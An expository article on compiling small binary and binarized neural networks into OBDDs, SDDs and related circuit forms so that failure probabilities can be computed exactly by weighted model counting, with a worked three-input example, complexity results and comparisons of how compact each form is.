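# Compiling small neural networks to Boolean circuits and sentential decision diagrams for exact probabilistic verification

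## Networks as Boolean functions, and the question of how often they fail

Probabilistic verification of a neural network means finding how likely the network is to fail, or to have some other property, when its inputs follow a given probability distribution. Methods for general networks often return a range. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe. When every input and every neuron takes only the values 0 and 1, logic can be used to compute the probability exactly. Such a network computes a Boolean function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 (false or true) to every setting of a list of 0/1 variables. Knowledge compilation translates a Boolean function once into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. The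 relevant forms here are ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs) and sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), on which computing a probability takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

The catch is that the diagram can be enormous, so the method has so far suited small networks.

### Neurons with only two outputs

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the results together with one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. Many networks use activation functions with a continuous range of outputs, but a step activation outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

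A step neuron outputs 0 or 1, so if a network of step neurons has binary inputs, every layer receives binary inputs too. Each neuron therefore computes a Boolean function, and so does the whole network if it has a single output. This idea appears in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which argued that because nerve cells either fire or don't, propositional logic can describe what a net of them does.

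The weights need not be binary for any of this to work. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 exactly when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

There are only eight possible inputs, so the left side has only eight possible values. Four are 0.95 or more, and the other four are 0.10 or less. Any threshold between those two groups gives the same function, as does the simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1. The trained parameters affect the function only by determining which inputs fall on each side of the threshold.

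A binarized neural network (BNN) also restricts the weights. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, to save memory and power. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the better of their two BNNs had a test error of 0.96%, against 0.94% for an ordinary network in the same comparison. The gap is wider on harder tasks, though it has narrowed a lot. *SURGE* (2026) reports that a binarized ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image classifier) reaches 62.0% accuracy on ImageNet with one-stage training and 66.7% with two-stage training. The real-valued original reaches 69.6%, and the 2016 method reaches 42.2%. Modern BNNs of this kind also multiply their ±1 values by real scale factors, so not every number in them is binary.

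"Binary neural network" has two meanings here. In the title of Shi and colleagues' paper, it means a network with step activations and real weights. In *SURGE*, the weights are also limited to ±1. The two kinds are trained differently. A step has zero slope almost everywhere, so training methods that follow slopes can't use it directly. Shi and colleagues train with a smooth S-shaped activation (the sigmoid) and replace it with steps afterwards. Courbariaux and colleagues keep a real-valued copy of each weight during training and treat the step as if it had slope 1 near zero.

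For logical purposes, a BNN with binary inputs is a special case of a step-activation network. If we recode −1 as 0 and leave +1 as 1, an input with weight +1 counts towards the neuron's threshold when it is true, and an input with weight −1 counts when it is false. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its n literals are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation and k depends on the bias. This is a cardinality constraint, and *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) bases its whole method on it. BNN layers usually also contain a real-valued normalization step, but it can only change k or reverse the inequality.

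Courbariaux and colleagues feed 8-bit pixel values to the first layer, so a Boolean treatment must either convert the image to black and white or treat each bit of a pixel as a separate variable. In the second case, the first-layer weights reach magnitudes of up to 128, and the layer's neurons no longer compute cardinality constraints.

### The example network

The following network will serve as the example throughout. It has three inputs, A, B and C, two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

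- h1 = 1 if and only if A + B − C ≥ 1
- h2 = 1 if and only if B + C ≥ 1
- y = 1 if and only if h1 + h2 ≥ 2

The first hidden neuron is the tidy version of the one from Shi and colleagues. Its truth table has eight rows:

| A | B | C | A+B−C | h1 | B+C | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
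| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **1** |

So y is 1 on three of the eight inputs, and the network's Boolean function is

y = B AND (A OR NOT C).

We can derive this without the table. The output neuron is an AND of h1 and h2, where h2 is "B or C" and h1 is "at least two of A, B and not-C". If B is 0, h2 is 1 only when C is 1, but then A is the only literal that can count towards the two h1 needs. So B must be 1 for the output to be 1. Then h2 is 1, and h1 needs only one more of A and not-C.

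(All the weights here are ±1, so this is almost a BNN. The exception is that h2 has no connection to A, whereas a fully connected binarized layer has a weight of +1 or −1 on every input.)

### Whether a network can fail, and how often

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns whether any input makes the network violate a given property. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) call this qualitative verification in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. Quantitative verification aims to find how many inputs violate or satisfy the property.

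They want the number because a network is produced by a statistical procedure, and its designers typically claim only that it works with high probability. Finding one bad input doesn't refute that claim. This matters particularly for adversarial inputs, which differ only slightly from a correctly classified input but get a different label. Zhang and colleagues write that in a typical robustness check such an input "almost surely exists". If so, the yes/no answer is nearly the same for every network and provides little information about any of them.

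A benchmark that Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used to test their verification tools for BNNs provides some evidence for this. Of its 960 robustness queries, only 125 have no adversarial input. For the other 87%, the answer to whether an adversarial input exists is "yes", whether the network fails on one nearby image or on most of them. It is unclear how far that figure applies to other networks, since it depends on how many pixel flips the queries allow. If they allowed few enough, "no" would be common.

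The yes/no question is still the right one where a single failure is intolerable. A proof that no failure exists also answers the quantitative question, since the probability of failure is then zero under every input distribution. Counting is worth the extra computation when failures exist and someone has to decide what to do about them. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) mentions choosing between models as one such case, since a yes/no verifier can't distinguish two candidates that each have some unsafe input.

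Baluta and colleagues define what to count with a single logical condition on inputs and outputs. For robustness, the condition is that the input differs from a chosen image in at most k bits and gets a different label. For fairness, the condition involves two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender, and the count shows how often the two outputs agree. For the example network, the condition will be y = 1.

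### Model count and weighted model count

The model count of a Boolean function f is the number of input settings on which f is 1. (A "model" here is a satisfying input, not a machine-learning model.) Dividing the model count by 2ⁿ, the number of possible inputs for n variables, gives the probability that f is 1 when all inputs are equally likely. The example network has a model count of 3 out of 8 possible inputs, so this probability is 3/8.

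Inputs are rarely equally likely. Suppose instead that each variable xᵢ is 1 with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The weighted model count adds up the probabilities of the satisfying inputs:

WMC(f) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x with f(x) = 1,

where P(x) is a product with one factor for each variable: pᵢ if xᵢ = 1 in that input, and 1 − pᵢ if xᵢ = 0. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, use the same formula to find the probability that a self-driving car's outputs obey a rule such as "brake if there is a red light". If every pᵢ is ½, the weighted model count is just the model count divided by 2ⁿ.

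Take P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.2 and P(C) = 0.1 in the example. Three rows satisfy y:

| A | B | C | Probability of the row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

They sum to P(y) = 0.19, about half the figure for equally likely inputs, mostly because y is true only when B is, and B is rarely true. A verified probability therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the network, and an exact calculation that uses the wrong distribution can still give the wrong probability. Assuming that the inputs are independent is also a restriction, but *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes how to turn questions about dependent variables into weighted model counts by adding variables to the formula.

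Listing every row of the table is feasible for thirty inputs, which give about a billion rows. Shi and colleagues work with black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A computer that checked a billion billion rows per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Checking only the images near a given one is feasible if they differ from it by just a few pixels. About 2.8 million images are within three pixel flips of a given image, but about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ are exactly ten flips away.

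### How hard the questions are

Listing rows isn't the only option, but results from complexity theory are fairly discouraging about whether some cleverer method always works. These results differ between the yes/no question and the count. They involve three classes of problem, and in each "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

**NP** is the class of yes/no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is SAT, the question of whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. "Can this network output 1?" is also in NP, because the evidence is an input that can be checked by running the network once. Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that this question is NP-complete for BNNs,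 meaning it is as hard as anything in NP.

Their proof builds a network from an arbitrary formula, representing true as +1 and false as −1. A neuron with weight −1 and no bias computes NOT. The OR of three inputs is the sign of their sum plus 2, since that total is −1 if all three are false and at least 1 otherwise. The AND of m inputs is the sign of their sum minus (m − 1), since that total is 1 if all are true and −1 or less otherwise. SAT formulas are usually written as an AND of ORs, so these neurons are enough, and the network grows in proportion to the formula. A fast method for deciding whether a BNN can output 1 would then be a fast method for SAT, which almost nobody expects to exist.

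**#P** (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to count the solutions rather than decide whether one exists. Baluta and colleagues prove that quantitative verification of BNNs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, using a construction that preserves the number of solutions. Goyal and Dutta's network also preserves this number, because it outputs 1 on exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Weighted counting is at least as hard as plain counting, because it includes plain counting as a special case.

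The gap between the two classes shows up even in a single neuron. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem of deciding whether at most k input flips can change the output with the problem of counting the inputs that give output 1 when some of the inputs are fixed. For one step neuron, the first problem is easy, because it is enough to try the k flips that move the weighted sum furthest towards the other side of the threshold. The second is #P-complete, because there is no such shortcut for counting how many of the exponentially many subsets of the weights have a large enough sum. This hardness requires weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, many subsets share the same sum and counting is easy. In multilayer networks, the first problem is NP-complete and the second is still #P-complete.

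**PP** contains yes/no questions about majorities. Its standard problem, MajSAT, is whether more than half of all inputs make a formula true. Threshold questions such as "is the probability of failure above 1%?" also belong to PP. In general, they are no easier than finding the exact probability, because a binary search over thresholds gives the exact count. For the example network, we can ask whether y is true on at least 4 inputs (no), at least 2 (yes) and at least 3 (yes), so the count is 3. With 256 binary input variables, this takes at most 257 questions, so a fast way to answer them would also be a fast way to count. Special cases can still be easy. For example, *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) gives a fast method for the majority question on formulas whose clauses have at most three literals, even though counting for those formulas remains hard.

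| Question about the example network | Answer | Where the general problem belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can y be 1? | Yes | NP |
| On how many inputs is y 1? | 3 | #P |
| Is y 1 on more than half of the inputs? | No | PP |
| What is the probability that y is 1? | 0.19 | Weighted counting, #P-hard |

Every NP problem is also in PP, and Shi and colleagues conclude that methods built on SAT solvers inherently scale better than methods built on counting, though counting methods support more powerful kinds of analysis.

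These are worst-case results, though. On standard assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for every network, including networks built to encode hard logic problems. A network trained to tell a 0 from a 1 may have a much simpler Boolean function than its size suggests, and compilation relies on this. If the function is simple enough, the slow step, translation, happens only once, and each later count is fast. Otherwise, the diagram outgrows the computer's memory before compilation finishes.

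## OBDDs and SDDs, and why counting on them is easy

A network of step neurons is already a kind of logic circuit, but working out P(y) one neuron at a time gives the wrong answer for the example network. With P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.2 and P(C) = 0.1, the truth table gives P(h1) = 0.55 and P(h2) = 0.28 for the first layer. The output neuron is an AND, so if h1 and h2 were independent, P(y) would be 0.55 × 0.28 = 0.154. They are not independent, and the correct value is 0.19.

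The product is too low because h1 and h2 share the variables B and C. When B is 1, h2 is always 1, and h1 is 1 with probability 0.95. When B is 0, the probabilities drop to 0.1 for h2 and 0.45 for h1. So both neurons are 1 more often than they would be if they were independent, which is what multiplying their probabilities assumes.

OR gates cause a similar error. The neuron h2 computes "B or C", which has probability 0.28, but P(B) + P(C) is 0.3. The sum counts the inputs with B = C = 1 twice, and those have a total probability of 0.02.

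Compilation rewrites the function as a circuit in which neither error can happen.

### Circuits where AND multiplies and OR adds

Most of the forms below are special cases of negation normal form (NNF). An NNF circuit consists of AND and OR gates whose inputs are literals (variables or their negations), the constants true and false, or the outputs of other gates. Several gates can use the output of the same gate. The size of the circuit is its number of wires. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) define more than a dozen languages by adding conditions to NNF, and compare how compact they are and which operations are fast on them.

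An AND gate is decomposable if its inputs share no variables. When the variables are independent, the inputs of such a gate are also independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. An OR gate is deterministic if at most one of its inputs can be true at a time. Its inputs are then mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. A circuit in which every AND gate is decomposable and every OR gate is deterministic is a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form).

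Here is one for the example network:

y = B AND (A OR (NOT A AND NOT C)).

The "NOT A" is logically redundant, but it makes the two sides of the OR mutually exclusive. The inner AND has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the OR has 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the outer AND has 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The calculation uses each wire once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. For a different input distribution, we change only the numbers at the literals. With every probability at ½, the same circuit gives ½ × (½ + ¼) = 3/8, which matches the truth table.

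Counting models in whole numbers requires one more property, smoothness, which means that all inputs of an OR gate contain the same variables. Consider h2 written as B OR (NOT B AND C). Each side has one satisfying setting of the variables it contains, which gives a total of 2, but h2 is 1 on three of the four settings of B and C. The left side should count as two because it doesn't contain C, which can be 0 or 1. Replacing the left side with B AND (C OR NOT C) corrects the total to 3. This problem doesn't arise with probabilities, because the missing factor is P(C) + P(NOT C) = 1. Darwiche and Marquis note that there is a fast way to make a circuit smooth while preserving the other two properties.

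Decomposability without determinism gives the larger class DNNF. It is easy to check whether any setting of the variables makes a DNNF circuit true, but counting those settings needs determinism. For the check, an AND gate can be true exactly when each of its inputs can, because the inputs share no variables and their settings never conflict. An OR gate can be true when any of its inputs can.

Determinism is also the hard property to verify. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding whether an OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, and so as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying input. OBDDs and SDDs don't need this check because their structure guarantees determinism.

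### Ordered binary decision diagrams

An OBDD represents a Boolean function as a directed graph without cycles. Each decision node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for 1. Nodes without outgoing edges are sinks, each labeled with an output of 0 or 1. Every path from the single starting node tests variables in the same order, though it may skip some. To evaluate the function on an input, we start at that node and follow the edges that match the input until we reach a sink.

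The neuron h1 is 1 when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true. With the order A, B, C, its OBDD has four decision nodes:

- The top node tests A. It leads to node L if A is 0 and to node R if A is 1.
- Node L tests B. If B is 0 the output is 0, and if B is 1 the path continues to node N.
- Node R also tests B. If B is 1 the output is 1, and if B is 0 the path continues to node N.
- Node N tests C. The output is 1 if C is 0, and 0 if C is 1.

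L and R share node N because, once exactly one of A and B is true, it no longer matters which one, and only C is left to check.

A decision node on a variable x is shorthand for the small circuit (x AND high) OR (NOT x AND low), where "high" and "low" are the functions that its 1-edge and 0-edge lead to. This circuit is deterministic, since x and NOT x can't both be true, and decomposable, since nothing further down tests x again. The probability at a node is therefore p × (probability of high) + (1 − p) × (probability of low). For h1:

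| Node | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 |
| L | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.18 |
| R | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Top | 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.18 | 0.55 |

Two rules shrink an OBDD without changing its function. The first is to merge two nodes if they test the same variable and have the same children. The second is to delete a node if both its edges lead to the same child, and connect its parents to that child. When neither rule applies, the OBDD is reduced. For a given variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced OBDD, a property called canonicity, and this is also its smallest OBDD. Two networks that compute the same Boolean function therefore have identical reduced OBDDs with the same order, even if their weights differ, so we can check whether they agree on every input by comparing the two diagrams.

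We can see how large an OBDD must be by fixing the first i variables in every possible way and counting the different functions of the remaining variables that result. Each one needs its own node, so an OBDD is small when few different functions remain for each i. For h1, the four settings of A and B leave only three functions (0, NOT C and 1). Capelli and colleagues give the example of parity, which is 1 when an even number of inputs are 1. However many variables we fix, only two functions are left, so the OBDD grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

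The order can greatly affect the size of the diagram. The function y needs four decision nodes with the order A, B, C, but only three with the order B, A, C, since the output is 0 as soon as B is 0. The difference is much larger for the multiplexer, which outputs one of 2ᵏ data inputs, selected by k address inputs read as a binary number. With 4 address inputs and 16 data inputs, 31 decision nodes are enough if the address comes first: 15 to read the address and one for each data input. If the data comes first, each of the 2¹⁶ settings of the data leaves a different function of the address, so the diagram has more than 65,000 nodes.

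### Vtrees and sentential decision diagrams

An OBDD branches on one variable at a time in a fixed order, while an SDD can branch on a whole formula. Instead of an order, an SDD uses a vtree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each internal node of the vtree splits the variables below it into a left group X and a right group Y.

Suppose that the top of the vtree splits all the variables of a function f into X and Y. Then we can always write

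f = (p₁(X) AND s₁(Y)) OR (p₂(X) AND s₂(Y)) OR … OR (pₙ(X) AND sₙ(Y)),

where exactly one of the pᵢ is true for each setting of X, and none of them is always false. The pᵢ are called primes and the sᵢ are called subs. Each pair (pᵢ, sᵢ) is an element, and the whole decomposition is a partition. A prime describes a case, and its sub is what remains of f in that case. The primes and subs are themselves SDDs, on the left and right parts of the vtree, and this continues down to literals and constants. The size of an SDD is its total number of elements.

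For h1, take a vtree that first splits {A, B} from {C}. There are three cases:

| Prime (case for A and B) | Sub (what remains) | P(prime) | P(sub) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are true | true | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one is true | NOT C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Neither is true | false | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.55 again. Multiplying is correct because primes and subs share no variables, and adding is correct because the primes are mutually exclusive. Every SDD is therefore a d-DNNF.

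We could also have split the middle case in two, "A but not B" and "B but not A", both with the sub NOT C. The result would still be a valid SDD for h1, so SDDs need extra conditions to be unique. A partition is compressed if all its subs are different, and to compress it we merge the elements that have the same sub by joining their primes with OR. Trimming removes two kinds of redundant partition, those with "true" as their only prime and those of the form {(α, true), (NOT α, false)}, which are equivalent to α. For a given vtree, every function has exactly one compressed and trimmed SDD.

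OBDDs are the special case of SDDs in which the left side of every vtree split is a single variable, so the primes are just x and NOT x. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2015) explain in *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation* that the compressed, trimmed SDDs on such a vtree correspond exactly to reduced OBDDs. With only three variables, the extra freedom of general SDDs doesn't help. The SDD for h1 in the table has nine elements, counting the partitions inside its primes, while the OBDD written as an SDD has six.

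### Combining diagrams with apply

We usually have a description of the function, such as a formula or a network, rather than a truth table. One way to compile this description is bottom-up, by making diagrams for the simplest parts and then combining them. The apply operation, from Randal Bryant's 1986 work on OBDDs, combines two diagrams into one for their AND or OR.

For SDDs on the same vtree, apply pairs every element of one partition with every element of the other. It takes the AND of the two primes, discards the pair if the result is always false, and otherwise combines the two subs with whichever operation we want. Here is how it builds y = h1 AND h2 on the vtree above. The SDD for h2 has two elements, (B, true) and (NOT B, C), so there are six pairs:

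| Case from h1 | Case from h2 | Combined prime | Combined sub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | B | A AND B | true |
| Both | NOT B | impossible | – |
| Exactly one | B | NOT A AND B | NOT C |
| Exactly one | NOT B | A AND NOT B | NOT C AND C = false |
| Neither | B | impossible | – |
| Neither | NOT B | NOT A AND NOT B | false |

Two of the remaining elements have the sub "false", and compression merges them into (NOT B, false). The probability is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. This calculation failed at the start of the section but works now because apply has matched up the cases in which h1 and h2 depend on the same variables.

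Apply caches each result, so it never combines the same two sub-diagrams twice. For SDDs, this means it takes time proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, provided it does not compress the result. For OBDDs, the same bound holds even when apply reduces the result.

Negation is easier, because in an OBDD we just swap the sinks 0 and 1, and in an SDD we keep the primes and negate the subs. The negation of h1 has the subs false, C, and true, so its probability is 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.45. Conditioning means fixing a variable to a value. If we set C to 1 in the SDD for h1, the sub NOT C becomes false, and compression and trimming leave only "A AND B". Its probability, 0.1, is the probability that h1 is 1 given that C is 1.

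The bound on apply covers a single step, so for k diagrams of size n it only guarantees a combined size of at most about nᵏ, and the result can in fact be very large. *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (Onaka, Nakamura et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that checks whether two strings of bits are equal. Each condition "xᵢ equals yᵢ" has a tiny diagram. But if the variable order puts all the x's before all the y's, the diagram for the whole function has to record the value of every x, which takes more than a million nodes for strings of 20 bits. An order that alternates between the strings needs only 60 decision nodes.

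### Compressed SDDs and the cost of apply

For years after SDDs were introduced, no one knew whether apply could be fast on compressed SDDs. Van den Broeck and Darwiche proved that it can't be in general. Their counterexample is a function of variables X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ that outputs the X with the same index as the first Y that is 1, or 0 if no Y is 1. They also add a variable Z that doesn't affect the output, and use a vtree that splits Z from the other variables at the top, and then the X's from the Y's.

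Without compression, this function has a small SDD. The primes at the top are cases such as "Y₃ is the first Y that is 1, and X₃ is 1", whose sub is true, or "Y₃ is the first Y that is 1, and X₃ is 0", whose sub is false. There are 2m + 1 such cases and each is easy to represent, so the total size grows as m². Compression requires merging all the primes whose sub is true into one. That prime is the original function, which the SDD must split into X's and Y's. Each of the 2ᵐ settings of the X's leaves a different function of the Y's, so the compressed SDD has at least 2ᵐ elements.

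Combining two compressed SDDs can therefore produce an exponentially larger one, and so can conditioning on a single variable, but negation is still fast.

Van den Broeck and Darwiche found that compilation worked better when SDDs were compressed. They tested 30 formulas from a standard collection of logic-circuit benchmarks, using a fixed vtree. Compilation succeeded on all 30 with compression but failed on 10 without it. On a formula with 50 variables, the compressed SDD had 890 elements and the uncompressed one had 9.2 million. In a harder collection, 17 circuits compiled with compression, but only one of those compiled without it.

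Their explanation is that caching works better when SDDs are compressed. Two sub-diagrams with the same function are then the same object in memory, so apply can look up the result if it has already combined them. Without compression, the same function can appear in many versions, and apply repeats the work for each one, often producing yet another version. On the formulas that compiled both ways, the uncompressed runs made 1.6 million non-trivial calls to apply, against about 68,000 for the compressed runs. The output of a call was also smaller relative to its inputs with compression, averaging 2.7% of the product of the input sizes, compared with 10.1% without. Exponential cases exist but seem to have been rare in these benchmarks.

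Compression also makes it practical to search for a better vtree during compilation, because each vtree then has only one SDD to consider. This made little difference to the easy formulas, but on one with 149 variables it reduced the SDD from 668,531 elements to 3,056 and made compilation about 400 times faster. These results may not fully carry over to neural networks, since all the benchmarks are hardware circuits, which engineers design in a modular way.

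### How compact each form can be

Darwiche and Marquis call one form at least as succinct as another if converting from the second to the first increases a representation's size at most polynomially. By this measure, DNNF is the most succinct of the forms described so far, followed by d-DNNF and then OBDD. Every OBDD is an SDD and every SDD is a d-DNNF, so SDDs fall between d-DNNFs and OBDDs.

Bova (2016), in *SDDs Are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, showed that an SDD can be exponentially smaller than any OBDD for the same function. The proof starts from the hidden weighted bit function, which counts how many of its n inputs are 1 and outputs the input at that position. For example, if three inputs are 1, the output is x₃, and if none are, the output is 0. OBDDs for this function are exponentially large in every variable order. Halfway through the inputs, the final count is still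 unknown, so almost any input already tested could be the output, and the diagram needs separate nodes for too many combinations of their values.

An SDD can branch on the count. Bova uses 2n cases of the form "exactly i inputs are 1, and xᵢ is 1" or "exactly i inputs are 1, and xᵢ is 0". They are mutually exclusive and cover every input, so they can serve as primes. Each has an OBDD of size at most proportional to n², because counting to i only requires a running total. The whole SDD has size of order n³. It isn't compressed, since its only subs are true and false, so Bova adds n + 1 new variables and gives each case a different literal as its sub. The resulting functions have compressed SDDs of size of order n³, but their OBDDs are still exponentially large, because setting all the new variables to 1 gives back the original function.

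SDDs also have a better size guarantee than OBDDs for formulas with a simple structure. Darwiche introduced SDDs in *SDD* (2011) and showed that an AND of ORs with n variables and treewidth w has a compressed SDD of size O(n·2ʷ). Treewidth measures how far the graph connecting variables that occur in the same OR is from a tree. The corresponding bound for OBDDs uses pathwidth, which measures how far the graph is from a line and is never smaller than treewidth.

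General d-DNNFs can be smaller still, but they are harder to work with. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) proves that even for structured d-DNNFs, whose AND gates all follow one vtree, negation can increase the circuit's size by more than any polynomial. This is a drawback for neural networks because a negative weight on a hidden neuron makes the next neuron depend on that neuron being 0.

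### Tree decision diagrams and tensor trains

Compressed SDDs are unique, but they can be large and apply can be slow on them. Capelli and colleagues introduced tree decision diagrams (TDDs) in April 2026 to avoid both problems while still using a vtree. A TDD has a set of nodes for each position in the vtree, and the nodes at one position stand for mutually exclusive cases of the variables below it. Each pairing of a case from the left branch with one from the right leads to at most one case at the position above.

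For h1 on the vtree that splits {A, B} from {C}, the position for {A, B} has the cases "both" and "exactly one", and the position for C has the cases C and NOT C. The output node accepts three pairs: "both" with C, "both" with NOT C, and "exactly one" with NOT C. Their probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to 0.55. The smallest TDD leaves out the case "neither" because it never leads to the output 1.

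As with OBDDs, the smallest TDD for a given vtree is unique, and its size is given by counting the different functions that remain after fixing the variables below each position in the vtree. Apply, negation, conditioning and reduction to the smallest form all take polynomial time. TDDs stay small for formulas of low treewidth, because a formula of treewidth k has some vtree for which the TDD needs at most 2ᵏ nodes at each position. However, Capelli and colleagues prove that every TDD for the hidden weighted bit function is exponentially large.

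They left open whether TDDs could ever be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. In September, Berkholz and Micun (2026) proved in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* that TDDs can't be. The proof turns a TDD into an OBDD by working up the vtree. At each split, it puts the OBDD for the larger branch on top and attaches a copy of the OBDD for the smaller branch to each of its sinks. The smaller branch has at most half the variables, so the copying compounds only about log n times. For n variables and at most w nodes per position, the OBDD has size O((√n · w)^(log n + 2)). This is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

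That can still be a big difference in practice. With 256 variables and w = 2, the formula gives an upper limit of 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, though many functions will need far less. Berkholz and Micun report that a TDD program called TiDiDi was "quite successful for a bottom-up solver" at the 2026 Model Counting Competition. They also show how to check quickly whether two TDDs on different vtrees represent the same function, which nobody yet knows how to do for SDDs.

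Tensor trains come from quantum physics and numerical computing rather than logic. They represent a truth table with n variables as a product of matrices. Each variable has two matrices, one for the value 0 and one for 1, and multiplying the matrices that match an input gives the output. An OBDD converts easily: the rows of a matrix stand for the nodes at one level, the columns stand for the nodes at the next, and a 1 marks an edge. To find a probability, we replace the two matrices of each variable with their weighted average and multiply. For h1 in the order A, B, C, this gives

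(0.5, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.1) → 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

The numbers in the middle are the probabilities that exactly one of A and B is true, and that both are.

Onaka and colleagues allow the entries −1, 0 and 1, and prove that tensor trains are more succinct than OBDDs, although the same operations take polynomial time on both. At each point in the variable order, an OBDD needs a separate node for each distinct function that remains after the earlier variables are set. A tensor train can be smaller because it can sometimes represent many of those functions as sums and differences of a few others. The hidden weighted bit function requires OBDDs and TDDs of exponential size, but has a tensor train of polynomial size, with matrices of at most 2n rows and columns.

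| Form | Splits variables by | AND of two diagrams | Negation | Size for the hidden weighted bit function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBDD | Order | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential |
| TDD | Vtree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Exponential |
| SDD, uncompressed | Vtree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| SDD, compressed | Vtree | Can be exponential | Polynomial | Left open by Bova |
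| Structured d-DNNF | Vtree | Polynomial | Can exceed any polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tensor train | Order | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

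## Compiling a single neuron

Each neuron needs its own diagram before apply can combine the neurons of a network. Most compilation methods use a simple fact about weighted sums to build this diagram without listing the truth table.

### The same neuron with a new threshold

The neuron h1 outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1. If A is 1, this condition becomes B − C ≥ 0, and if A is 0, it becomes B − C ≥ 1. Each case is a neuron on B and C with the original weights, and the two differ only in their thresholds. In general, setting an input with weight w to 1 lowers the threshold by w, and setting it to 0 leaves the threshold unchanged.

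So once we have set the first few inputs, they affect the output only through the remaining threshold. The settings A = 1, B = 0 and A = 0, B = 1 both leave the test −C ≥ 0, so their paths lead to the same node in the OBDD of h1.

Exact ties like this are rare with real weights. The neuron that h1 simplifies, 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52, leaves −1.05·C ≥ −0.63 when A = 1 and B = 0, and −1.05·C ≥ −0.43 when A = 0 and B = 1. Both are the same function, NOT C, because the left side can only be 0 or −1.05, so any threshold above −1.05 and up to 0 gives the same result. This range is called an equivalence interval, and two paths can share a node if their remaining thresholds fall in the same interval.

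### The Chan–Darwiche algorithm

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first presented in 2003) uses this idea in an algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of a class from several pieces of evidence, which it treats as independent within each class. On a log-odds scale, each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight to a total, and the classifier outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With binary evidence, such a classifier is a step neuron.

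*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that uses three pregnancy tests and reports a pregnancy if its probability is at least 90%. The probability is 94.8% if the first test is positive and the second negative, and 92.4% if the first is negative and the second positive. Although these probabilities differ, the third test has the same effect on the decision in both cases, so one node can represent both.

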